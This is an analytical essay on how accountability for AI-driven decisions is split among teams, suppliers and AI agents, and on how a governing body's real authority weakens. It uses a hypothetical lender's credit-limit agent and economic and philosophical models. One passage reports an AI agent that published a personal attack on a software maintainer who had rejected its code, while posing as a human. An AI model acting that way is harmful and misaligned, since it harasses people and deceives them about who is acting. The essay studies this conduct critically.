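# How accountability for AI-driven decisions becomes divided, and how central control weakens as a result

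## What accountability and central control consist of

Accountability for AI-driven decisions concerns who must explain and defend a decision an organisation made with the help of artificial intelligence, and who bears the consequences if it was wrong. Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to grant credit, screen applicants and check benefit claims. Large organisations usually try to govern this use centrally, through a board or senior committee that adopts a policy, keeps a list of the systems in use and approves new ones. But the decisions come from business teams, outside suppliers and, increasingly, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools and other software, with limited human direction. Whether the central body still directs those decisions, and whether anyone can properly answer for them, depends on what "accountability" and "control" mean, and people use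 both words loosely.

### Accountability as a relationship

In 2007, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a strict definition of accountability to help assess whether the European Union had the accountability deficits its critics alleged. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

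Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens argues that the actor must also face possible consequences, because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information. The consequences need only be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold an actor accountable. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who has no power to fine may still win redress for a complainant. Different bodies also often do the judging and the punishing. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

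Much of what companies call accountability fails this test. A lender that publishes a description of its credit model is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but this gives nobody in particular the right to question the lender. A policy that promises "accountable AI" describes a virtue. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this usage, in which "accountable" is a form of praise, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. An organisation can show much of the virtue while being subject to very little of the mechanism.

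Responsibility differs from accountability. It can mean having a task, or having contributed to an outcome in a way that deserves blame or credit. An engineer whose coding error lowered a thousand credit limits is responsible in the second sense, even if no forum ever calls her to account. Her chief executive may have to answer for the error without having contributed to it. Bovens points out that French, Spanish, German and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of this pair of English words, so a multinational's policy that names an "accountable" executive may lose the distinction in translation.

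Liability, a legal duty to pay or be penalised for a harm, is one of the consequences an actor may face. It often falls on the organisation as a whole. Courts prefer this because they can then address the collective result without determining which official did what.

Control is the hardest concept to separate from accountability. Bovens uses it to mean having power over someone, which includes orders, budgets and rules issued in advance. Accountability works mainly after the fact, although people who expect questions do change what they do beforehand. It is therefore one of several forms of control. But it is the forum's control over the actor, which is little indication of how much control the actor has over the outcome. A regulator may be able to fine a bank and end its chief executive's career, even though the chief executive has almost no control over the software that set the limits.

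Central control here means the ability of an organisation's governing body to know of, change or stop the decisions made in its name. The governing body is an actor that has to explain these decisions to regulators and courts, and to do so it must also act as a forum and question its own managers. If it questions them badly, or they do not know the answers, it cannot give regulators and courts a reliable explanation.

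### The usual central structure

Financial supervisors have set out in some detail what they expect a centre to have. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for every financial institution it supervises. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), the board and senior management must set the risk appetite, policies and lines of accountability. A firm may use an existing committee if it provides adequate oversight. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that firms need a register, which MAS calls an inventory, of each system's approved uses, its training data and the humans accountable for it. They also need an internal process for reporting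 incidents.

The requirements are stricter for riskier uses of AI. A firm that uses AI to proofread emails needs only a basic policy, while one that uses it for credit decisions faces closer scrutiny. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists October 2027 as the date for the oversight and risk management requirements and October 2028 for the controls over a system's life cycle. Firms must therefore list their AI systems and assess their risks a year before they must have the full set of tests and monitoring in place.

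The remaining part is approval before deployment. MAS had already reviewed how banks handle it in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which covers validation before launch, and monitoring and change management afterwards. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists cross-functional oversight forums (committees of risk, legal, technology and business staff) among the good practices that MAS saw at banks.

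The register and the incident reports give the centre information. The policy lets it change what teams do, provided that they follow it. Approval lets it stop a system, though typically only once, before launch. Between launch and the first reported incident, the centre relies on whatever monitoring the teams do and choose to report.

There is no reliable count of how many organisations have all this. BSI (2026), the British standards body, cites three surveys. In one, 83% of organisations had an AI steering committee or task force or intended to set one up, and 53% had a formal approval process. The 83% includes intentions, so it overstates how many organisations had such a body. In another survey, 40% had board- or committee-level oversight, and in the third, 30% had AI risk assessment. A Cisco survey, covered in CIO.com's *The struggle for good AI governance is real* (2026), found that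 three in four organisations had a dedicated AI governance process and 12% called theirs mature.

Below the committee, many firms divide the work into three lines, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The current version is IIA (2020). The first line is the business, meaning the people who deliver products to customers and their support staff. The second line is risk and compliance, whose specialists advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which gives the governing body an independent opinion on whether the rest works.

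The business remains responsible for managing risk, even where the chief risk officer reports directly to the board. The IIA concedes that risk and compliance staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is independent, and it protects that independence by making no management decisions. There is good reason for this, since auditors who made such decisions would end up auditing themselves, but it means that the people best placed to tell the board unwelcome facts about a system cannot switch it off. This separation is part of the standard design even before AI is involved.

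### A lender whose AI agent sets credit limits

Take an invented lender that issues credit cards and uses an AI agent to set each customer's limit and revise it every month. The agent runs on a general-purpose language model that the lender rents from a model provider. For each customer it does the following:

1. It retrieves the application and the account history, and requests a credit file from an outside data supplier.
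2. It runs a risk score that the lender's data science team built.
3. It applies written instructions from the product team, which owns the card and has a target for growth.
4. It sets a limit and generates a short statement of reasons. Large increases go to a human case reviewer, and every other limit takes effect at once.

Compliance checked the agent before launch, and the executive committee approved it. Seven parties now have some part in how the lender sets its limits.

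| Contributor | What it can know | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model performs in general testing; little about this lender's customers | The model, through new versions | The lender's access to the model |
| Data supplier | Where its records come from and how often they are wrong | The records and fields it sells | Its own data feed |
| Data science team | How well the score predicts default, overall and by group if it looks | The score and its inputs | The use of a faulty version of the score |
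| Product team | Growth, complaints, and the exact instructions in force | The instructions, the targets and the threshold for human review | The agent, on any working day |
| Compliance | The approval file and whatever the teams report | The conditions of approval | The launch; afterwards, only by persuading the product team or the committee |
| Case reviewer | The single case on the screen | That customer's limit | That one increase |
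| Executive committee | Quarterly summaries, and incidents that someone escalates | Policy, budgets, targets and staff | The whole agent, by formal order |

The committee has the most power to stop things but the least information. In economic terms, it holds formal authority, the recognised right to decide, while the product team holds much of the real authority because it has the information.

Suppose the product team rewrites one instruction so that the agent gives more weight to regular monthly pay. Limits for self-employed customers fall by a third. The score has not changed, so the data scientists' charts look normal. The reviewer sees only large increases, so these cuts don't reach the reviewer. Compliance has the old instruction on file. The committee gets an average limit for the whole portfolio, which barely moves because the self-employed are a small group. The product team would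 find the problem if it broke the figures down by type of employment, but it has no particular reason to.

Then a regulator writes to the lender. External forums often hold the organisation itself to account, which Bovens calls corporate accountability, or the person at its top, which he calls hierarchical accountability. In the hierarchical kind, that person takes the blame externally and questions subordinates internally. Both approaches avoid the many hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone to account when many people each contributed part of an outcome. This case meets every element of his definition of accountability, because the chief executive has to appear, the regulator can question and judge her, and she may lose her job. But her explanation will be of little use until somebody finds the instruction.

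Control can also exist without accountability. The model provider could change every limit in the portfolio by releasing a new version, yet it answers to no forum that represents these customers unless a contract or law creates one. The agent answers to no forum, because an actor in Bovens's scheme is a person or an organisation, and software cannot be fined or dismissed. The reasons the agent generates for each limit may be useful evidence, but a person still has to take responsibility for them.

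### The claim to be tested

The claim is that the people who must answer for a decision and the people or systems that can change it come apart.

In *AI is spreading decision-making, but not accountability*, published by the trade site CIO.com on 6 May 2026, Chris Drumgoole of the IT services company DXC Technology describes a familiar sequence. Business teams try AI tools outside the formal process, early results look good, and adoption speeds up while controls lag. When something breaks, everyone turns to the chief information officer (CIO) to fix it and then explain it. The CIO runs the infrastructure but may never have authorised the decision. Jessica Eaves Mathews, a lawyer, blames companies for deploying "at production speed" but governing "at committee speed".

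The article's thesis is that accountability, when tested, falls on a single party, but its interviewees disagree about which one. Mathews expects courts to look first to the company that deployed the system, and doubts that having bought it from a vendor will be much of a defence, though she calls a lot of this speculative because there is so little case law. Drumgoole names the CIO. Ojas Rege of OneTrust, which sells governance software, says that the business owner stays accountable for the outcome. Jonathan Tushman, chief technology officer at the insurance software firm Hi Marley, says that disputes over whether to proceed often end up with the chief executive or the finance chief. They may all be right, since a court case, an outage and a boardroom deadlock are dealt with in different forums. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports similarly varied answers across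 studies, including the technology chief, the vendor and the board.

These are anecdotes, several of them from people with something to sell. IBM (2026), which also sells AI and consulting, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. Two-thirds of the CIOs and chief technology officers said that others hold them accountable for AI systems they do not fully control, and 70% of all respondents said that teams across the business deploy technology faster than the IT department can track. It is unclear how much the first figure reflects AI in particular, because executives rarely have full control over what they are accountable for, and there is no comparable figure for older technology, such as payroll software in 2015. The second figure is more relevant to central control, because the centre cannot stop a system it cannot track.

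The consultancy PwC's *Who decides when we don't?* states the claim most strongly: "The appearance of control replaces control itself." This goes well beyond a gap between answering for decisions and making them, because it implies that the centre does not notice the gap.

Any delegation creates some separation. When human underwriters set credit limits, the chief executive did not pick the numbers either, and nobody thought accountability had collapsed. The claim therefore depends on what happens once she asks why the limits fell. It holds if she cannot find out, or cannot get them changed, before the next monthly revision goes out, but not if the register leads her to a named person who knows the answer and her order to stop takes effect the same day. AI could even make this easier, since one agent with a complete log should be simpler to halt than four hundred underwriters with their own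 habits. IBM reports 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls into their AI systems than at those that govern by hand. This is a correlation reported by an interested party, and better-run firms may be more likely both to build in controls and to have fewer incidents, but it is a reason not to assume that central control must weaken.

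## How responsibility divides among many contributors

The product team's new instruction cut limits for the lender's self-employed customers, but compliance had approved the agent, and neither the data scientists nor the executive committee noticed the change. Each group can reasonably hold the others responsible.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official personally, by what that official caused and chose.

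### Judging each contributor

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets out two tests of individual responsibility. A person meets the causal test if the outcome would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. They meet the volitional test if they could have done otherwise, meaning they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Assigning responsibility then mostly involves dealing with excuses.

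People in large organisations can excuse an act by saying "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true. But if that excused them, it would also excuse the colleague who would have done it instead, and the next one, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would not have happened without it, assuming no other act was sufficient to produce that result.

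Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Even if nobody at the lender could have predicted which instruction would hurt which customers, rewriting the instructions of a system that sets every limit is an obvious way to hurt some group of them. A competent manager would have asked for a breakdown. People who say they had no choice usually mean that their options were bad, and they are still responsible for the one they chose.

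It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, it was hard to name anyone who had caused all the environmental damage, but easier to find people who had failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit. Even after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the harm can be much larger than all the shares combined, because a few ordinary lapses can add up to a disaster. To address the remainder, he proposes that organisations appoint overseers to monitor their structure and change it or recommend changes, so that someone can be blamed for the next failure even if many people contributed to it. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because much of the knowledge comes from friends among the staff. He also admits the irony of addressing the problem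 of too many hands by adding more people.

An inquiry that avoids names makes it harder to redesign an organisation after a failure. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately blamed no individuals and cited a "failure of imagination". Anyone redesigning the agencies could not tell from its report which offices had failed to share information. A bank that reviews an AI incident and finds "insufficient monitoring" has the same difficulty. It needn't punish anyone, but it has to know who could have looked at the figures and didn't.

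### What software adds

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it even harder to find someone who will answer for a harm. She described four barriers. The first is many hands, since one person rarely makes all the development decisions at a software company, and its products depend on other software and on hardware. The second is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable natural hazards. The third is that people blame the computer itself, which she likens to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights in their products but their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

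*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the barriers to machine learning. Some people define the problem and choose the data, others pick a type of model and train many versions of it, someone decides which version is best, and another group monitors it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow when someone selects the final version. Many teams also start from a model that a large company has already trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

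The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because a statistical model will get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues describe a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it misses one, the engineers can say that the model is performing within its expected error rate. If the patient does not accept this as a reason for her own missed tumour, they can call it a bug, and if she does not accept that either, they can go back to the error rate. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough and released the system. Developers can also blame chance, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can change how well it detects tumours.

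Cooper and colleagues don't regard any of this as inevitable. They point to research on algorithmic fairness, where many computer scientists set out to train models that resist biased data instead of writing off discrimination as a bug or an inherent property of the method. This is encouraging because it shows that a profession can stop accepting an excuse, but a better training method doesn't make anyone answer for a biased model already in use.

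When many contributors make blame hard to assign, one proposal is strict liability, under which a party pays without proof of fault. This would move the cost of harm from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent it, and people might take more care as a result.

### Why sharing a loss weakens care

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Several people produce something together. Each chooses how much effort to make and bears the burden of it, and nobody else can observe that effort. Everyone can see only the joint result, which the members divide among themselves in full.

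A group gains whenever a member makes an effort that adds more to the joint result than it costs. But the member weighs that cost against only their own share of the addition. To have the right incentives, every member would have to receive all of any gain and bear all of any loss from their effort, which is impossible when the members' shares can only add up to the whole. Holmström proved, under fairly general conditions, that no way of dividing the full result leads self-interested members to the efficient level of effort.

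Suppose that five of the lender's teams could each have run a monthly check of limits by type of employment. One check, by any of them, costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100, which the teams would otherwise share equally. A team that runs the check spends 30 to save itself 20, so no team runs it, and the lender loses 100 that it could have prevented by spending 30. If only three teams shared the loss, each would bear about 33, so a team would gain by running the check if it expected the others not to, even though the check and the teams' competence were unchanged.

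If the five agreed to pay 6 each towards a single check, each would come out 14 ahead. But they would first have to know about the danger, and then be able to tell whether the team they paid had done the work properly, which is difficult when effort is hidden.

Holmström's solution is an outsider who can fine the members more in total than the loss itself. If the board fined every team 100 whenever this loss occurred, each team would rather spend 30 on the check than let it happen. But a team might still hope that another team will run the check, and in a real company, some of the fined teams would have had no way to prevent the loss.

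Employees rarely bear a fifth of a loss in money. They risk a bonus or a reputation, and many check things because they think they should, so the figures don't predict what would happen at a particular company. The model is useful because care fails in it even though everyone is competent and knows exactly what the danger is. More training would not help these teams, but putting the whole loss on one team that can run the check would. Thompson makes the related point that accountability is a weak incentive unless it is aimed at things people could reasonably believe they are responsible for.

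### The dispute over responsibility gaps

In all these cases somebody could have prevented the harm, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can cause harms nobody could have prevented. A manufacturer is normally held responsible for a machine because it can predict and control what the machine does. If the machine keeps learning while in use, the manufacturer can no longer do either, and it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer or the user for any harm that follows. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

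Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four in 2021. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for the harm. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain to one another what they did and why. A public accountability gap is the same failure between a public body and its citizens. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or are in no position to prevent it. An organisation can have some of these gaps and not others. The lender can find out who wrote the instruction, so it has no culpability gap, but it may still be unable to tell a plumber why his credit limit fell.

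Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, divide this debate into fatalists such as Matthias, who think nobody can close the gap, and deflationists such as Peter Königs. In 2022 Königs questioned whether responsibility gaps are a real problem, since existing institutions may cope with any leftover blame. Daniel Tigard had gone further in 2021 and denied that there is a gap at all. In his view, part of holding people responsible is demanding that they put things right from now on, which they can do whether or not they foresaw the harm.

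Much depends on why people want someone held responsible. The plumber wants his limit back and perhaps some compensation. For that he needs a liable organisation, not a culprit, so Königs seems right about him. A regulator who wants to prevent a recurrence needs an explanation, which compensation does not provide.

Thompson's treatment of ignorance also makes Matthias's gap smaller. Matthias thinks it unfair to blame people for harm they could not predict, but Thompson holds that they can be blamed if they should have expected harm of that kind. Anyone who puts a learning machine to work knows that it will do things they did not specify. Some harms will still be of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, but this is also true of other new technologies, such as new drugs and bridges.

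### A theorem about unassignable responsibility

In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga claimed to have turned the fatalist position into mathematics. They consider a group of people and AI agents who influence one another and jointly produce an outcome, and they try to give each member a share of the responsibility for it. A legitimate allocation has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
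2. Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a loop that includes at least one person and at least one AI agent. The lender would have such a loop if its agent proposed increases, the case reviewer accepted or rejected them, a second AI agent revised the risk score based on the rejections, and the first agent then used the new score. If people only review the output and no feedback reaches the agents, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agents are.

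An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it acts in a way its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor does not share. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two.

The main lemma is that no member of the loop can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability higher than 1 − *L*, where *L* is the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in it. Every member's prediction depends on some agent whose behaviour is partly hidden, and this includes the agents' own predictions, since each agent depends on how the others respond. By the second axiom, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − *L* either, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). The fourth axiom requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible once *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

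Suppose both of the lender's agents score 0.9 on each measure. Their compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.67 for a loop of three. Each member can carry at most 0.19 of the responsibility, and all three together at most 0.57, which leaves 0.43 unassigned. In practice the shortfall would be larger than the theorem implies, because two of the three members are AI agents, which cannot answer to a forum for their portions, and the only person in the loop can carry no more than 0.19.

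The arithmetic follows from the premises, but several of them are hard to accept. The worst is the second axiom, which caps a share of responsibility by a probability. Both run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. A driver who runs a red light may have a one in a hundred chance of hitting somebody. If she does hit somebody, the axiom limits her share to 0.01, and completeness then requires someone else to take the other 0.99. The axioms therefore can't be satisfied even in this case, which involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate allocation always exists below the threshold, but they assume that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is untrue of the driver. Courts do consider what a defendant could have foreseen, but they generally use it to decide whether she is liable, and once she is, she can owe the whole loss.

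The lemma also looks doubtful. Its proof limits how much information a member has about the outcome, and concludes from this that the member must be unlikely to foresee it. But a reviewer who knows nothing about an agent's internal workings can still be 95% sure of an outcome that happens 95% of the time.

Another problem is that the theorem gives no share of responsibility to whoever approved the loop from outside. It covers only outcomes on which members of the loop alone have a causal effect, and the proof that such outcomes exist treats the loop as fixed. At the lender, this excludes the executive committee, which could have refused to let one agent learn from a reviewer's rejections of another agent's proposals. The committee clearly had a causal effect in the ordinary sense, and the lemma puts no limit on what an outsider could foresee. The committee is a natural place to look for the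 missing 0.43, and Thompson's design responsibility would assign it at least some of that share.

The threshold also moves in a strange direction. These are the figures for loops of different sizes in which the lowest compound autonomy is 0.81:

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Most that the members can carry together | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
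| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.14 | None |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.90 | None |

Adding three more members to the lender's loop would eliminate the shortfall, because each one adds 0.19 of capacity regardless of what they did. This is close to the opposite of the many hands problem, where more contributors make it harder to hold anyone to account. Non-vacuity gives some protection against spreading responsibility too thinly, but only if the minimum share is set above 0.19.

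Tibebu and Shemtaga say that no additional oversight, transparency or auditing can help above the threshold so long as autonomy stays the same. That condition matters because transparency can itself reduce autonomy. If better logs let the supervisor see what an agent knows, the agent's epistemic autonomy falls by definition, and the system may drop below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this and count it as a reduction in autonomy, but the distinction is unlikely to matter to a manager who has fixed the problem by installing better logs.

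The paper tests the predicted threshold on 3,000 random groups, each of five people and five agents, and finds no exceptions. The program calculated the unassigned share of responsibility from the theorem's own formula, so an exception would have meant a coding error. The paper says that the tests check internal consistency and do not validate the model for real systems. None of its worked examples crosses the threshold as first described. A hospital has a compound autonomy of 0.175 against a threshold of 0.67, a trading firm comes close at 0.62, and an office of elected officials has no loop. A tenth of the responsibility goes unassigned only when the trading agents' autonomy is raised to 0.70, and all these values are assumptions.

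The paper's loop condition is still useful. When an agent and its reviewer adapt to each other, their separate effects need not add up to the total, so even a full record of what each did may not be enough to determine who caused a gradual drift. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest keeping agents from adjusting to reviewers' responses within the same decision cycle, which seems sensible whether or not the theorem holds. Deciding what counts as a cycle may be difficult, though. The lender's original agent has no loop within one month, but it has one over a year, because the product team reads the results and rewrites the instructions the agent follows.

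They also propose giving responsibility to coalitions when dividing it into individual shares fails. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Human-Algorithm-Hybrids as (Quasi-)Organisations*, likewise argue that when human and algorithmic actions are closely intertwined, nobody can attribute the result to individuals, and the law may have to treat the combination as a collective actor. This would help a victim who needs someone to sue. But it is open to Thompson's objection that purely collective responsibility leaves all the members equally to blame or equally excused, and that particular people still have to pay and carry out the reforms. The lender, for example, is already a collective actor, and fining it does not settle which of its teams should have checked the figures.

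### Interviews with people who work on AI

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (August 2026) address a similar question without the mathematics. They ask under what conditions accountability for AI is unachievable "regardless of effort". Their database search returned 472 publications, and they kept 15 papers after screening and following up citations. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability, 13 with technical specialists, seven with lawyers and seven with people who study AI's social side. From these they derived 20 conditions in nine categories, and turned each condition into a diagnostic question.

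They treat the problem of many hands in more detail than Nissenbaum does. They distinguish responsibility that spreads among teams inside one organisation from responsibility that spreads along a supply chain. They add a newer form in which AI systems train other systems or start further agents, so the list of contributors is never final. This last form has less evidence than the others, with 11 passages in the literature and four in the interviews, compared with 25 and 23 for spreading within an organisation.

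The literature and the interviews differ in emphasis. The opacity of AI systems accounts for 54 coded passages in the papers and 16 in the interviews. The practitioners talked more about unclear or contested law, which accounts for 38 interview passages. Another 20 interview passages concern people who build or run AI without knowing about, or using, the standards meant to guide them, a condition that none of the 15 papers mention. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these counts do not measure how common a condition is. One person coded all the transcripts, although the whole group discussed the categories, and the original interviewers had not designed their questions for this analysis.

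The conditions also reinforce one another. Nguyen and colleagues found 13 possible links between categories and kept the eight that at least three passages supported. For example, spreading work across many actors makes a system harder to trace and gives each actor someone else to blame. One engineer imagined a developer making the excuse, "I am just using someone else's component."

They then tried the 20 questions on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and detected 17 of the conditions. Much of the material comes from one incident, in which an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw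 supported the agent.

The score of 17 is less striking than it sounds. Any software, even a spreadsheet, would fail some of the questions, such as whether the system is a legal person and whether it can learn from punishment. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, and they tested no ordinary one for comparison. In the matplotlib case, a person also set the agent running and could have prevented what it did, but the forum couldn't find that person. A registration requirement might have solved this problem.

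"Regardless of effort" is also stronger than the argument that follows, which places the conditions on a continuum. At one end, an organisation can deal with responsibility that has spread among its own teams by allocating it clearly and tracking who does what. Most conditions lie in the middle and would need new rules or different incentives. Accountability is strictly unachievable only at the far end, where someone tries to hold the AI system itself to account. That is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't prevent anyone from questioning the people around the system.

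One of the 20 conditions, which Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, is that someone is formally responsible for a system but lacks the authority to intervene in it. This is very close to the claim that the people who must answer for a decision are not the people who can change it. Only six coded passages describe the condition, three from the literature and three from the interviews. The study therefore shows that people who work on AI recognise the condition, but it provides very little evidence of how often it occurs.

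## How formal authority and actual decision power separate

The lender's executive committee could have ordered the product team to withdraw the new instruction, but it didn't know anything was wrong. Economists have a standard model of this kind of situation, where a governing body keeps all its formal powers while other people make most of its decisions.

### Why a superior approves what she hasn't checked

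Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* why a person with formal authority over a decision may not have real authority over it. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will often choose not to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate. (They call him the agent, which is confusing where AI agents are also involved.) The two can carry out one of several projects or none. All the projects look the same until someone investigates them, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. At the lender, the principal is the executive committee, the subordinate is the product team, and the projects are different sets of instructions for the AI agent. A decision then goes as follows:

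1. Both parties investigate. The principal finds out what every project would bring with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise this probability by working harder, at an increasing cost.
2. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes.
3. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, and she approves it.
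4. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choices suit her. He gets *b* from his own favourite and β*b* from hers. Their expected payoffs are:

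- Principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her checking
- Subordinate: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − the cost of his investigation

She approves proposals she can't assess because α is above zero, which makes them worth more to her than doing nothing. If the product team's ideas did the lender more harm than good on average, the committee should reject any it had no time to check.

Suppose that *E* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.7. The team's proposal prevails with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Then AI lets the lender's teams put forward six times as many proposals. If the committee spreads the same total attention over all of them, *E* falls to 0.1. AI also helps the product team investigate, which raises *e* to 0.9. The team's proposal now prevails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although nobody has changed a single rule about who decides. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any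 real company, but they make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Situation | *E* | *e* | Committee's choice prevails | Team's proposal prevails | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| AI informs the team, volume stays the same | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Volume rises, the team is no better informed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
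| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Decision power shifts from the committee to the team mostly because the committee lacks time. The team's better information makes little difference as long as the committee can still check most of what it approves.

Losing real authority does the committee little harm if the team wants almost exactly what the committee wants, but a lot of harm if the team is chasing a growth target. Excluding the cost of checking, the committee's expected payoff goes from 0.6*B* + 0.28α*B* to 0.1*B* + 0.81α*B*, which is an improvement only if α is above about 0.94. At an α of 0.5, the committee loses nearly a third of its expected payoff.

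In PwC's version of the claim, the centre is deceived, whereas Aghion and Tirole's principal knows she is approving things she doesn't understand. She is right to approve them, given how little time she has.

### The trade-off between checking and initiative

A subordinate's investigation is wasted whenever the principal overrules him, so the more she checks, the less effort he makes. He works until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit to him, (1 − *E*)*b*. She checks until the burden of a little more checking equals its expected benefit to her, (1 − α*e*)*B*, so she checks less when he is well informed and she trusts his choices. If the volume of decisions forces the committee to check less, the team has more reason to investigate, and as the team becomes better informed, the committee has less reason to check.

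Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should give a manager more people than she can comfortably supervise, because subordinates are more likely to believe she won't interfere if she is visibly too busy than if she merely promises not to. Some overload at the centre may therefore be deliberate and healthy. But the manager in their model chooses how many subordinates to hire, whereas a committee whose teams have all adopted AI may become overloaded without having chosen it.

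Urgency also reduces checking. When a delay would use up much of a project's useful life, the principal reviews the project only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Principals may also check less when several equal principals share the benefit of a good decision, since each hopes that another will do the checking, much as the lender's five teams did in Holmström's model.

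In the model, well-informed teams may also stop helping the centre to check. Suppose the product team has background knowledge that would make the committee's investigation easier. The team gets β*b* if the committee becomes informed and expects *eb* if it doesn't, so it gains from sharing only when β is greater than *e*. With β at 0.8, it would share when *e* was 0.7 and keep quiet once AI had raised *e* to 0.9. A team that the committee could not overrule would have no such reason to keep quiet, so under these conditions the committee might learn more by giving up its formal authority.

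Checking does not always discourage good work. Aghion and Tirole model a search for good ideas, which they contrast with cases where everyone knows in advance which action is wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking improves behaviour. A committee that checks whether the agent uses a customer's ethnicity to set limits need not worry about stifling anyone's initiative.

An uninformed principal can also make some use of her formal authority by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules out a particular kind of harm. The lender's committee, for example, could demand a breakdown of limits by type of employment before any new instruction took effect. This works only if the evidence is verifiable and the committee knows which harm to ask about.

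The agent's limits mostly take effect without anyone's approval, though, which is closer to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead, and the principal can stop him later, but does so only if the project is doing more damage than stopping it would. If switching off the agent would cost the lender $50,000 a day in lost business, the committee would tolerate a fault that cost $40,000 a day, even if it knew all about the fault. So even a perfectly informed committee can lose real authority if stopping the system becomes expensive enough.

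### Giving the AI to the principal

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model by replacing the principal's own investigation with an AI system. The system finds her favourite project with probability *E* and costs her nothing beyond the cost of developing the system. She then decides whether the AI or a human worker has the final say, and the worker decides how hard to investigate.

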